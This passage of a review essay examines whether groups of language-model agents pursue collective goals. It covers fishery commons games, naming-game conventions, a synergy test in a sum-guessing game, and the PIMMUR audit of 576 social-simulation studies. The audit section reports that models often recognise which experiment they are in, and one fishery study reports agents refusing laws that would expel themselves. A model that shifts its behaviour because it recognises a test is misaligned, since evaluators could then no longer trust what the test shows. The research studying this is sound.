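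When Piatti and colleagues removed conversation for the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In most of the conversations that did take place, agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. Groups also survived four months longer on average when an added sentence told each agent how much everyone could take before the stock started to fall. So the agents had a reason to restrain themselves all along but often hadn't worked out where the limit was.

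### Newer models at a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, on a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven fish a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover this. On the standard lake, 72.5 per cent of groups reached the twelfth round with at least one agent left. This is well above GPT-4o's 53.3 per cent, but the rules differ and the older figure includes the pasture and the river, where the models did worse.

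Rehm also let agents write laws. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, the software tests it on a copy of the world, and the agents vote after seeing a summary of its effects. Laws that pass run automatically in every later round. They can cap catches, move savings or expel a member. In two versions of the game the lake shrinks, and in the harsher of the two it can't feed all five agents. The table shows how often groups completed the game without anyone starving, over 40 runs per cell.

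| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end (need: 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to help when there is enough fish, but the improvement is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. On the smallest lake, a group without reserves could avoid starvation only by expelling someone. Across all three lakes, 16.9 per cent of proposed laws named a member to expel in their summary, but only 1.6 per cent of those laws passed.

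To find out why, Rehm took one law that expelled a member and changed only when it took effect. Agents voted for it 8 per cent of the time when the summary named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion came later and the summary showed nobody leaving. Showing agents the full program did not close the gap. A group trying to survive would judge the law by its effects, whether or not the summary named a victim.

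Newer models are not uniformly better at cooperating. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to cooperate even when doing so required no sacrifice. Bin Tareaf had small open models play a game in which four agents can pay into a common pot. Each point paid in returns 0.4 points to every member, so the group gains 0.6 points and the giver loses 0.6. People typically start by giving about half of their money and then give less and less, but seven of the eleven models ended up giving more than at the start, three gave the same and one gave less. The chance to fine one another, which makes people give more, lowered gifts in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, so the rising gifts may not reflect a growing commitment to the group.

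### Whose aims explain the results

The naming game is good evidence that agents interact but weak evidence that they pursue a collective goal. The prompt rewards each agent for matching its partner, and no agent gains more from M than from Q. The agents also cannot have intended a convention for the whole population. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether the prompt described a single opponent or a population, and every answer was a single opponent. The agreement on M was emergent, since nobody had written it into any agent, but it was a by-product of many individual attempts to match a partner.

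The members' individual behavior is also enough to predict the outcome, without assuming a group goal. In the follow-up study, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to say each word after every possible history. They then simulated groups from these tables without calling the model again, and the results closely matched those of live agents. The word a group settles on may differ from its members' first choices, but it follows from their reactions and the random pairing, as the village's decision about the bridge followed from the votes and the procedure.

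The fishery experiment supports a similar conclusion, though less precisely. Piatti and colleagues also tested each model alone on choosing a sustainable catch. The scores accounted for 92 per cent of the differences between models in how long their groups survived. But no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30 per cent of the time, so the better groups also needed their conversations. This is coordination in the sense used earlier, because agents fished less as a result of what others said.

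The aims in the fishery mostly came from its designers. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes agents as balancing their individual goals against "the collective goal of sustainability", but sustainability is the researchers' measure of success. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of the game without conversation and instructs each agent to maximise its own harvest over the long run. If the five agents then preserve the lake, they may only be following this instruction competently.

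Convention formation recurs across many models, but the winning word depends on the model. Small changes to the set-up can also affect whether a convention forms. One of Bin Tareaf's models, Phi-3, formed conventions in 90 per cent of runs when its persona was written as a sentence and in none when the same persona was written as a table. The small version of Llama 3.1 never formed one in the standard set-up but always did with a self-interested persona. In the fishery, even GPT-4o's groups succeeded in only eight runs out of 15.

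### What correction would look like

Both games include disturbances, unlike most of the towns and villages. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 groups came closest to correcting for them. Groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents, and a group on M stayed there until ten of its 24 agents were committed to Q. The lopsided reactions of single agents explain this pull towards M, much as the shape of a bowl explains why a marble rolls back to the bottom, so the behaviour doesn't show that the group wanted M.

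The game can't show whether a group is pursuing a collective goal, because agents can only name a letter and the group has no other means to try. Researchers could let agents warn others about the committed agents, refuse to play with them, or give up points to keep them out. If agents gave up more points than they could expect to win back, using whichever means remained available, the reward for matching would no longer explain their behaviour.

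Piatti and colleagues disturbed the fishery by adding a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The number of runs in which the fishery survived fell from eight in 15 to five, which could easily be chance. The average agent's total catch also fell by almost half. In one run that went well, the newcomer caught a lot in its first month and less after the others discussed this with it. The four did respond to the disturbance, but each had its own catch to protect, and the newcomer ran on the same model, which may simply give in to polite requests.

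A scripted newcomer that never gave in would be a harder test. The four would have to find another way to save the lake, such as cutting their own catches to make up for the newcomer's or agreeing on a penalty. Researchers could also announce which month is the last. An agent that cares only about its own catch would have no reason to leave fish in that month, but a group that valued the lake itself would leave some.

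In Rehm's shrinking lake experiment, some groups did change their methods. When Rehm let the agents use extended reasoning before proposing and voting, 11 of 40 groups on the smallest lake avoided starvation, all by reducing their membership. When the groups instead started with 100 units of savings in a common treasury, 11 of 40 also succeeded, and ten of these kept all five members by sharing out the savings. We would expect groups with a collective goal to reach the same outcome in different ways, but an agent trying to avoid its own starvation also has reason to share savings or expel somebody else.

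The two explanations make different predictions when the law would expel the voter. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to pass their own law if it turned out to name them than if it named another agent. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for it 85 per cent of the time when it named another agent and 3 per cent when it named them. Persuading agents to accept their own removal took an added sentence in the prompt. Approval ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent depending on which sentence Rehm added, and reminders of a duty to the community raised it. The evidence that the group's survival mattered to agents would be much stronger if they voted for their own expulsion without such a reminder, and only when the lake could not feed everyone.

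## A statistical test for coordination across a group

In the fishery, researchers can read what the agents agree and count what they catch. Most groups' records show coordination less clearly. Agents may act alike because they share a prompt, and they may work together while acting differently. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test that uses only a log of what each agent did in each round. It measures whether the group's combined state predicts its next state better than the agents' individual states do.

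### Ten agents and a hidden number

Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the software adds them up. If the total equals a hidden target, the group wins. Otherwise every agent gets the same feedback, "too high" or "too low", and guesses again. The agents can't talk, don't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are.

Agents that all reason alike can get stuck. Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 137, and each keeps halving the range that remains. They all start at 25 (a total of 250, too high), then try 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too high), 15 (150, too high), 13 (130, too low) and 14 (140, too high). No whole number lies between 13 and 14, so they never hit 137 by all guessing the same number. They could reach it if seven said 14 and three said 13, but nobody tells them who should say which.

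Riedl first ran 7,150 trial games with GPT-4.1. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half, probably because randomness makes identical agents guess differently. The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten, the size at which the game seemed hardest, in each of three conditions.

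The plain prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number" and recommends halving the range, a strategy that traps identical agents. In the persona condition, each agent also gets a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 of these, and the software drew ten for each group. The theory-of-mind condition is named after the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think. It keeps the personas, and each agent is also told to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

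### Information in the whole and in the parts

The test uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. A note that always reports a toss correctly carries one bit of information about it. A note that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits, and a note about some other coin carries none.

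Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed the group-level score that Riedl uses:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here I is mutual information, and V is the state of the group, which in the guessing game is the distance between the total and the target. X is a single agent's guess, expressed as its distance from an equal share of the target. The first term is the information that the group's present state carries about its next state. The formula then subtracts the information that each member's present guess carries about the group's next state. Because the games are short, Riedl sorts all values into two classes, high and low.

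Suppose two agents each answer 0 or 1 at random, except that if their answers match in one round, they match in the next, and if they differ, they differ again. The group's state is its parity, meaning whether the two answers add up to an even or an odd number. The current parity determines the next one, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. One agent's answer alone gives no information about the next parity, since the other agent is equally likely to have answered 0 or 1. The score is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

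Now suppose the two agents copy each other. A coin toss decides their first answer, and both repeat it forever. Their shared answer predicts the next one perfectly, which adds 1 bit to the score. But either agent's answer alone predicts it just as well, so the score loses 1 bit for each agent, giving 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Ten such agents would score 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

The parity case is pure synergy because the two answers are informative only when combined. In the copying case, several agents each carry all of the information, which is pure redundancy. The score therefore penalizes perfect consensus. The 24 agents that have all settled on the letter M would score 0 because there is no variation left to predict.

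According to Rosas and colleagues, a positive score is enough to show that the whole carries information beyond its single parts, but a negative score is inconclusive because the formula can subtract the same shared information once for every member. They tested the score on ten simulated birds. When the birds didn't avoid each other at all, they circled in a tight flock, which the score failed to detect because each bird's position was already enough to predict where the flock would go. Looser flocks, which formed and broke up again, scored above zero.

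A high score doesn't require a purpose either. In the two-agent case, neither agent is trying to preserve the parity. Rosas and colleagues also got a positive score, 0.58, from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The cells form moving patterns, which have no goals. The types of pattern on the board before a collision predicted which types would remain afterward better than the individual cells did.

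Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, nevertheless propose to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes that matter for the task. Earlier sections use the word differently. The convention M arose from interaction without anyone writing it in, but it has no synergy once everyone follows it. They also point out that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what time, so a researcher has to justify those choices and check that other choices give similar results.

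### Shuffling the record

Riedl added two finer measures. Pair synergy measures how much two agents' current guesses together reveal about the pair's next guesses, beyond what either guess reveals alone. Triplet information measures how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. It does not subtract what the guesses predict individually or in pairs, so it can be high whether the three agents complement or duplicate each other.

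All of these measures tend to come out too high in short games, where accidental patterns look like information. Riedl therefore compares each real game with shuffled versions of itself. The paper describes one of the shuffles in two ways that aren't equivalent. In a log with a row for each round and a column for each agent, they work like this:

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
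| Rows: swap guesses among the agents within each round | Every round's guesses and total | Who made which guess |
| Columns, as the main text has it: shift agents' guesses in time | Each agent's own rhythm | The match between agents in the same round |
| Columns, as the appendix has it: reorder blocks of rounds for all agents together | What the agents did alongside each other | The order of events beyond a block |

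If a real game scores higher than its row-shuffled versions, it matters which agent makes which guess, so the score doesn't come from interchangeable agents whose guesses happen to add up. If it scores higher than its time-shifted versions, the score doesn't come from each agent's own habits, such as slowly lowering its guess. If it scores higher than the versions with reordered blocks, the order of the rounds matters, so the score doesn't come from the mix of guesses alone.

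Shuffling in time doesn't rule out a common cause, and this game has one, because all ten agents get the same feedback. Suppose eleven agents (an odd number avoids ties) learn each round whether most of them guessed high or low, and each then independently guesses the opposite of the majority with probability 0.6. The group's state provides 0.194 bits of information about its next state, and each agent's guess provides 0.016 bits about that next state. The score is therefore 0.194 − 11 × 0.016, or about 0.02 bits, which is small but positive even though the agents respond only to the shared feedback and not to one another. Swapping guesses within rounds would barely change the score, because the agents are interchangeable. Shuffling in time would disrupt the pattern, so the unshuffled game would still tend to score higher than the time-shuffled versions.

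To deal with this, Riedl simulates agents that only halve the range and removes from the data what they would have done. This is the most relevant comparison for deciding whether agents adapt to each other or just to the feedback.

### What the three conditions produced

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong.

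| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-level score above its shuffled value | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplets predict the group's next error | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

The plain groups, whose agents had no reason to think about each other, show clear synergy but no sign that triplets move with the group's result. The theory-of-mind groups show nearly the opposite pattern. Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind groups act as an integrated, goal-directed unit, but triplet information sets them apart, not the synergy score. Riedl also finds that three agents predict the next error no better than the best pair among them, so the agents had lined up with the group's result in a largely redundant way.

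A separate statistical model showed that agents in some groups also took different roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others or changing their guesses at a different pace. These differences were more common with personas than without, and most common in the theory-of-mind groups, where one agent explained that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely". The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

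The evidence for synergy is weaker than the smallest p-values suggest. Only about 3.5 per cent of single games had a significant group-level score, less than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The strong result comes from pooling the games, which can detect an effect too faint to see in any one game but can also depend on a few extreme values. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the share of significant games was almost the same, 3.3 per cent, but the pooled p-value was 1.

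The choice of baseline matters even more. When Riedl sorted guesses into three classes and removed only steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups had significant pair synergy and the theory-of-mind groups didn't (p = 0.99). Against the simulated range-halvers, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl trusts the second comparison more, which seems right, since it removes what agents would do if each followed the feedback independently. If so, most of the synergy in the plain groups was not cooperation. But the case for the theory-of-mind groups then depends on one modest p-value among many tests.

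### Whether coordination helped

With GPT-4.1, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running at least 100 groups in each condition.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Group-level score, pooled p | Triplet information, pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
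| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.66 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | < 0.001 | 1.00 |

Personas raised the win rates of all four models by 3 to 20 percentage points. Adding the instruction to think about others raised Llama 70B's win rate by two more points but lowered those of the other three models by 4 to 13. So the prompt that produced the most team-like behaviour in GPT-4.1 didn't reliably help models win.

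The small Llama's results also show that triplet information can be high in groups that fail. Most of its groups swung between too high and too low until the game ended. The measure captures only how predictable a group is, and such swings are easy to predict. The pooled tests and the corrected scores don't always agree. Gemini's group-level score fails the pooled test but is clearly above its shuffled value in the persona and theory-of-mind conditions.

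Qwen3, a reasoning model, needed extra help. Its agents noticed that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions and repeated the same reasoning, often without considering that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl added a line telling agents who kept re-evaluating to repeat their last guess. This let the games proceed, but it also gave the agents part of the solution, since a group settles more easily when some members stop changing their guesses.

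*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, with human groups of the same sizes playing for the same targets. In games where players learned how far off the total was, as well as whether it was too high or too low, 19 per cent of people in groups of 10 to 17 kept one number from start to finish without being told to, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model agent kept one number throughout. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", the large human groups took 12.9 rounds on average, about as many as the models, which took 12.4 to 14.6. But people improved from game to game, and the models mostly didn't.

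Maini and colleagues also told agents to develop consistent roles. In small groups, this brought no systematic gain, and most models needed more rounds. Rewarding a model in training for keeping its guess and giving a sensible reason worked better. Groups did best with the model from midway through training, when agents sometimes kept their guess and sometimes changed it. By the end, agents almost never changed their guess, and groups did worse.

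For GPT-4.1, Riedl looked for a link between coordination and success within the groups' first ten rounds. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014), and each increased the other's effect on the odds of success by about 27 per cent. This fits the game, where agents have to agree on the direction and differ in the details. About 23 per cent of groups had finished before round ten, so Riedl corrected statistically for their absence. A further analysis suggested that the theory-of-mind prompt improved results by raising synergy, but the p-value for this effect was 0.053, and the prompt didn't raise the overall success rate.

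Tighter connections between agents can also make a group do worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, let ten copies of a small model see some of each other's past moves in six games, one of them a sum-guessing game. In every game, the agents' choices depended on the moves they could see. In the guessing game and the two others where imitation helps the group, more visibility helped or did no harm. In a game about contributing to a common pot, the groups did best when agents couldn't see each other's moves, because when they could, not contributing spread among them.

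Riedl's measures also don't test whether a group does better than a single agent would. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by that of a single agent with the same computing budget, and calling it real collaboration only when the ratio is above 1. In the guessing game, a single agent allowed to name the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The game puts the group at a disadvantage by design, so it is good for studying how agents coordinate but can't show that a group outperforms one agent.

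### Whether a prompted collective counts

GPT-4.1 agents combined roles with alignment to the group's result only when a prompt asked them to think about roles and complement the group. Every agent in every condition was also told to hit the target. The experiment therefore supplied both the goal and much of the method.

One can reply that a prompted collective is still a collective. An orchestra plays what a composer wrote, and its conductor tells the players to listen to each other, but we still consider it a group. Riedl's conclusion that prompts can steer systems "from mere aggregates to higher-order collectives" fits this view.

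The reply is right about the source of the goal, because a group can adopt a seeded goal as a charity adopts its founder's. But the prompt didn't specify who should guess high and who should guess low, so any division the agents reached was their own, and emergent in the sense used so far. The Smallville guests did less when they turned up at an appointed time.

But the reply depends on the ten agents forming a collective, and they might instead be ten individuals following the same instruction. We count an orchestra as a collective because it does things that the separate instructions to its players don't explain, such as finding a substitute when the oboist falls ill. In the guessing game, it is hard to tell a collective from ten individuals, because even an agent that aims only to obey its prompt will try to make the group's total come out right.

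Even compensating for a bad member is weak evidence of coordination here. Suppose that one agent always says 50 while the target is still 137. The other nine halve the range as before, and their guesses go from 25 through 12, 5, 8 and 10 to 9. The group's total ends up alternating between 140 and 131. The nine make up for most of the disturbance without knowing that a stubborn agent exists, because they respond to feedback, much as a thermostat does when somebody opens a window.

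A fairer test would wait until a group has settled into roles, replace the agent that has been guessing low, and check whether another takes over its part. Riedl didn't run this test. The synergy score may even favour groups that would do badly on it. Riedl and Rosas note that synergy is fragile, because losing one element can destroy it, while redundancy makes a system robust. To hold on to a goal when members drop out, a group needs members who can stand in for each other, and this redundancy lowers its score.

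Researchers could also give ten agents the recorded feedback from another group's game. Each agent would still reason about its supposed partners and choose a role, but its guesses would no longer affect the feedback anyone receives. If the agents in these sham groups complemented each other as well as agents in real groups do, the instruction and the common feedback would be enough to explain the coordination. If the real groups did better, their agents must have been adapting to one another through their only channel, the one word of feedback each round.

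## What a review of 576 simulations found

Riedl's agents got their goal from the prompt, and *The PIMMUR Principles* helps estimate how often prompts influence the results of such studies. Its September 2026 revision covers 576 studies, reported in 350 papers between December 2022 and May 2026, in which researchers looked for social behaviour among interacting language-model agents. The reviewers registered their plan in advance and repeated five published experiments after removing the faults they had found.

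### Six requirements

PIMMUR stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism, six requirements that the reviewers drew up after reading 39 papers.

| Requirement | What a study needs | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents with different backgrounds, values or characters | A study of friendship networks whose agents differed only in name and number of friends |
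| Interaction | Agents that respond to what other agents do | A study of herd behaviour that told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer |
| Memory | Agents that keep and digest what they learn | A rumour study in which each agent only rephrased the message it had just received |
| Minimal control | Prompts that don't instruct agents to produce the result | The fake-news study that told agents to show confirmation bias |
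| Unawareness | Agents that can't tell which experiment they are in | A copy of Sugarscape, a famous simulation of agents gathering sugar on a grid |
| Realism | A comparison with data on real people | A study that compared its agents only with a theory of friendship and enmity |

The test for minimal control is to delete a sentence from the prompt that the simulation can run without. If the reported result would probably disappear, the sentence was steering the agents. Whether a sentence counts as steering depends on what the study claims. In Smallville, the party would not happen without Isabella's intention to hold it. That intention would count as steering if the claim were that towns of agents organise parties by themselves, but not if the claim were about how news travels. In Emergence World, a researcher could delete the line that makes voting a civic duty and compare how many votes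 the Claude agents cast with the original 332.

The reviewers judged that 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one requirement and only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six. They couldn't fully assess the rest because information was missing. The table below gives the share of studies that met each requirement, leaving out those with missing information on that requirement. The reviewers regard these shares as upper bounds, because a study that doesn't publish its prompts is probably no better than one that does.

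| Requirement | All 576 studies | Norms, institutions and culture (27 studies) | Open-ended societies (10 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Minimal control | 46.7% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 40.0% | 87.5% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 24.0% | 0% |

The figure of 91.1 per cent is less bad than it sounds. If passing one requirement had nothing to do with passing another, only about 4 per cent of studies would be expected to pass all six, which is the product of the shares in the first column. Most studies have agents that differ, interact and remember. Studies fail mainly on the other three requirements, and a study can fail on realism even if nothing is wrong with how its agents behave.

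The two right-hand columns cover the studies closest to the question of group goals. In the open-ended societies, which include Smallville and Moltbook, the researchers did not set out to produce any one phenomenon. The percentages for steering and recognition are consistent with eight studies with usable prompts. Three of the eight had prompts free of steering, and in seven of the eight most models failed to guess the purpose. One different verdict would move a percentage by 12.5 points.

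The high score for unawareness is also less reassuring than it looks. An open-ended town has no textbook counterpart for a model to name, but the agents may still know well how towns, elections and parties go in stories. The low score for minimal control fits the published prompts of such towns better, since they tend to assign duties, roles and ambitions.

### Who judged the prompts

The reviewers could not rerun all 576 simulations with one sentence removed from the prompt, so they gave six language models, all released in 2026, each study's prompt and stated aim and had them judge whether the prompt pushed agents towards that aim. On average, the models found steering in 50.6 per cent of cases, but GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27 per cent. For studies of norms and institutions, those two models found it in 85 and 30 per cent respectively. The overall figure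 of about half is therefore an average of widely differing judgements.

The reviewers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations from 20 papers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The six models' kappas averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61. If both judges find steering in half of all cases, a kappa of 0.49 means that they agree about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

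The models tended to find steering more often than the human judges did. They often counted personality traits in a prompt as steering, whereas the judges considered them a normal way to make agents different. The true share of steered studies may therefore be below half, though unpublished prompts could raise it. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this finding. Models also screened the papers, and their agreement with humans was much higher there. On a sample of 100 records, the models' majority verdict matched the human decision 97 times.

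### When a model recognises the experiment

The reviewers also tested whether the same six models could recognise a study's purpose. They showed the models each study's instructions, told them to forget those instructions, and asked what social phenomenon the user was studying. Three models judged whether the answers were right. On average, the six models recognised the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases.

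Some kinds of experiment were much easier for the models to recognise than others. They identified 91 per cent of the studies of public goods and shared resources, a category that includes fisheries like Piatti's, and 63 per cent of the few coordination games, which resemble the naming game. They identified 62.5 per cent of the studies on norms and institutions and 25 per cent of the open-ended societies.

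This matters for group goals because an agent that recognises a tragedy of the commons also knows its lesson, that overuse ruins a shared resource. Five agents that each recall this lesson may all fish less, and an observer may mistake the result for a joint commitment to the lake. However, the test measures what a model can say when asked, and a model may recognise an experiment without acting on that knowledge. Most of the models in Piatti's fishery emptied the lake almost at once, so if they did recognise the dilemma, it did little to prevent overfishing.

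The 65.2 per cent figure also comes from models of 2026, while many of the studies used much older ones. In the pilot review of 39 papers, an earlier set of models that included GPT-4o recognised 50.8 per cent. The reviewers take this as a sign that better models make worse subjects, which is plausible, though the two figures come from different sets of papers. The reviewers also asked the models a leading question, which mentioned that the instructions might replicate a social experiment.

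The reviewers suggest using models trained only on old texts. One such model, Talkie, has a knowledge cutoff of 1930, so its training texts can't include the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of balanced friendships, which appeared in 1946. If agents running on Talkie still sorted their friends and enemies as the theory predicts, they would not be repeating it from training. But old texts also describe parliaments, churches and clubs, so using such a model could rule out recall of later experiments but not imitation of human institutions.

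### Five experiments run again

The reviewers chose five experiments that had published their full code, claimed some resemblance to human behaviour, and broke the rule on steering or the rule on recognition. They compared each original design with a corrected one.

The fake-news experiment had 30 agents, two of which initially believed a false story. Over 20 rounds, the agents talked to each other, reflected and decided what to believe. The original prompt told them that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. With this instruction, 56.1 per cent of the agents believed the story at the end, and without it 32.8 per cent did. The 23-point gap has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.5 to 35.1 points. When the reviewers reworded the prompts, the gap shrank to 16 points.

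That one instruction thus accounted for about two fifths of the belief. *The PIMMUR Principles* describes this as a collapse, but a third of the agents still believed the story, so the spread of false news did not depend entirely on the instruction. The 18 simulations in each condition all used the same six stories, which is a narrow base. Without the instruction, agents often asked for independent verification or relied on the model's existing knowledge. When given false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, nearly all the simulated groups unanimously disbelieved them within five rounds. The agents may not have reached that agreement collectively, since each could reject the claim from its own knowledge of geography.

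The second experiment tested Heider's theory with three agents. A trio is balanced if all three are friends, two friends share an enemy, or all three are enemies, and unbalanced if two friends of the same person dislike each other. The original prompt told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be negative or positive. In the corrected version, the agents had personalities, talked to each other and described their opinions in their own words, which a program then sorted into positive and negative. The share of balanced trios fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent in 640 simulations of each version.

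Part of the explanation is that agents recognised Heider's theory, which they frequently cited in their reasoning in the original version. In the corrected version, an agent with two friends who were enemies usually remarked on the problem and kept both friendships. But the correction also removed information, and an agent that has to guess how the other two feel about each other may fail to balance the trio even if it is trying to. When the reviewers made their changes separately, the switch to conversation had a negligible effect, the personalities lowered the share by 14 points, and the step meant to hide the theory lowered it by 26. That last step also replaced the stated relationships with a group conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of not recognising the theory from the effect of not knowing the relationships.

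It is also unclear whether 34.4 per cent is low, because the rate expected by chance depends on how one-sided feelings count. If every relationship is mutual, there are eight possible patterns and five are balanced, so random opinions would produce 62.5 per cent. If one agent can like another who dislikes it, there are 64 patterns, and only five of them, or about 8 per cent, are balanced if balance requires mutual feelings. The reviewers' agents are well below chance on the first calculation and well above it on the second.

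In the third experiment, a telephone game, 15 agents passed a message down a line. The original prompt included the instruction to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without these words, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. A third group, which the reviewers told to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ significantly from the group with no instruction (P = 0.079). The reviewers conclude that the accuracy came from the prompt. The faster drift without the accuracy instruction supports this well, but a p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence that agents with no instruction are as inaccurate as agents told to be inaccurate.

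For the fourth, on herd behaviour, the reviewers used 2,152 multiple-choice questions. The original prompt listed the other agents' answers. In the corrected version, the agent heard their opinions in conversation and had to work out what most of them thought. The odds that an agent abandoned its own answer were 1.54 times as high with the list as in conversation. For example, if 40 per cent of agents abandoned their answers after seeing the list, about 30 per cent would do so in conversation. In some configurations, conformity disappeared in the corrected version.

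The fifth experiment had a different outcome, with similar results in the original and corrected versions. New agents joined a network one at a time and each chose up to three friends. In the original, they saw how many friends everybody already had. In the corrected version, each newcomer talked to every member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose on that basis. A few agents became very popular in both versions. With each doubling of the number of friends, the number of agents with at least that many fell to about 54 per cent of its previous level in the original and 46 per cent in the corrected version.

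The confidence interval for this difference is wide because each run had only 300 agents. The reviewers had cut the number from 2,500 because every newcomer has to talk to everyone already there. The two networks may therefore differ in ways the experiment couldn't detect, but the broad pattern remained without the numbers in the prompt. That pattern doesn't require a common goal, just as a few restaurants can get most of a town's diners without anyone aiming for that result.

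### Bearing on group goals

The reviewers selected the five experiments partly for breaking the rules, and say they could not rerun the rest. The results show that steering and recognition can produce a large part of an effect, but they don't show how many of the other 571 studies would change in the same way. The experiments ran on older and smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. None of the five was set in a town, a game world or an agent-only platform, so nobody has yet rerun Smallville or Emergence World with such corrections.

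The audit mainly targets claims that simulations resemble human societies. The reviewers say their principles don't apply to studies that only test whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. Failing on realism is therefore weak evidence about whether agents share a goal. Agents on Moltbook could pursue a common project in a way unlike anything on Reddit, and a simulation could match human data perfectly because every agent follows its own instructions. The realism requirement is hard to apply even when judging resemblance to human societies. In the pilot review, human judges marked Smallville as realistic, but in the full audit none of the open-ended societies passed.

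Steering and recognition are relevant to group goals because an aim can enter a simulation from outside through either one, so both belong to the question of source. The interaction requirement corresponds to the question of interaction. A group also needs memory to keep a purpose for longer than a single exchange.

None of the six requirements covers correction, so a study could meet them all without anyone having blocked the group's path or removed its leader. The 14 studies that passed are more likely than the others to show something the researchers did not build in, but whether it is a collective goal remains to be tested.

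### Whether simulations can be validated at all

The dispute is older than language models. Since the 1970s, social scientists have built agent-based models, in which many simple simulated individuals follow rules and a pattern appears in the group as a whole. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, recall that many lost interest in these models because one with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any data, and because other researchers could seldom replicate the results, some of which came from software bugs. Such a model also shows only that a mechanism can produce a pattern, and several different mechanisms may produce the same pattern.

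Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models probably make validation harder, although the models were supposed to help by making the simulated individuals more lifelike. Nobody can say exactly why a model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Models also exaggerate the stereotypes of the groups they play, may repeat historical events from their training instead of producing them afresh, and can have an agent recall something that never happened to it. When an agent in a simulated town drafts a law, researchers can't look up the rule behind it, as they can when a bird turns in an older model of a flock.

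The review sorted 35 simulations by how the researchers had checked their results. In 14, the main check was a loose resemblance to well-known social patterns, and in 12 it was the judgement of people or language models, as with the believability scores in Smallville. Twelve relied mainly on human data, and some simulations used more than one of these checks. Hardly any relied mainly on checks of internal consistency, such as varying the settings to see whether a result holds. For group goals, this check is the most useful, since it can show whether a result depends on one line of a prompt. The journal version states the review's conclusion in its title, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025).

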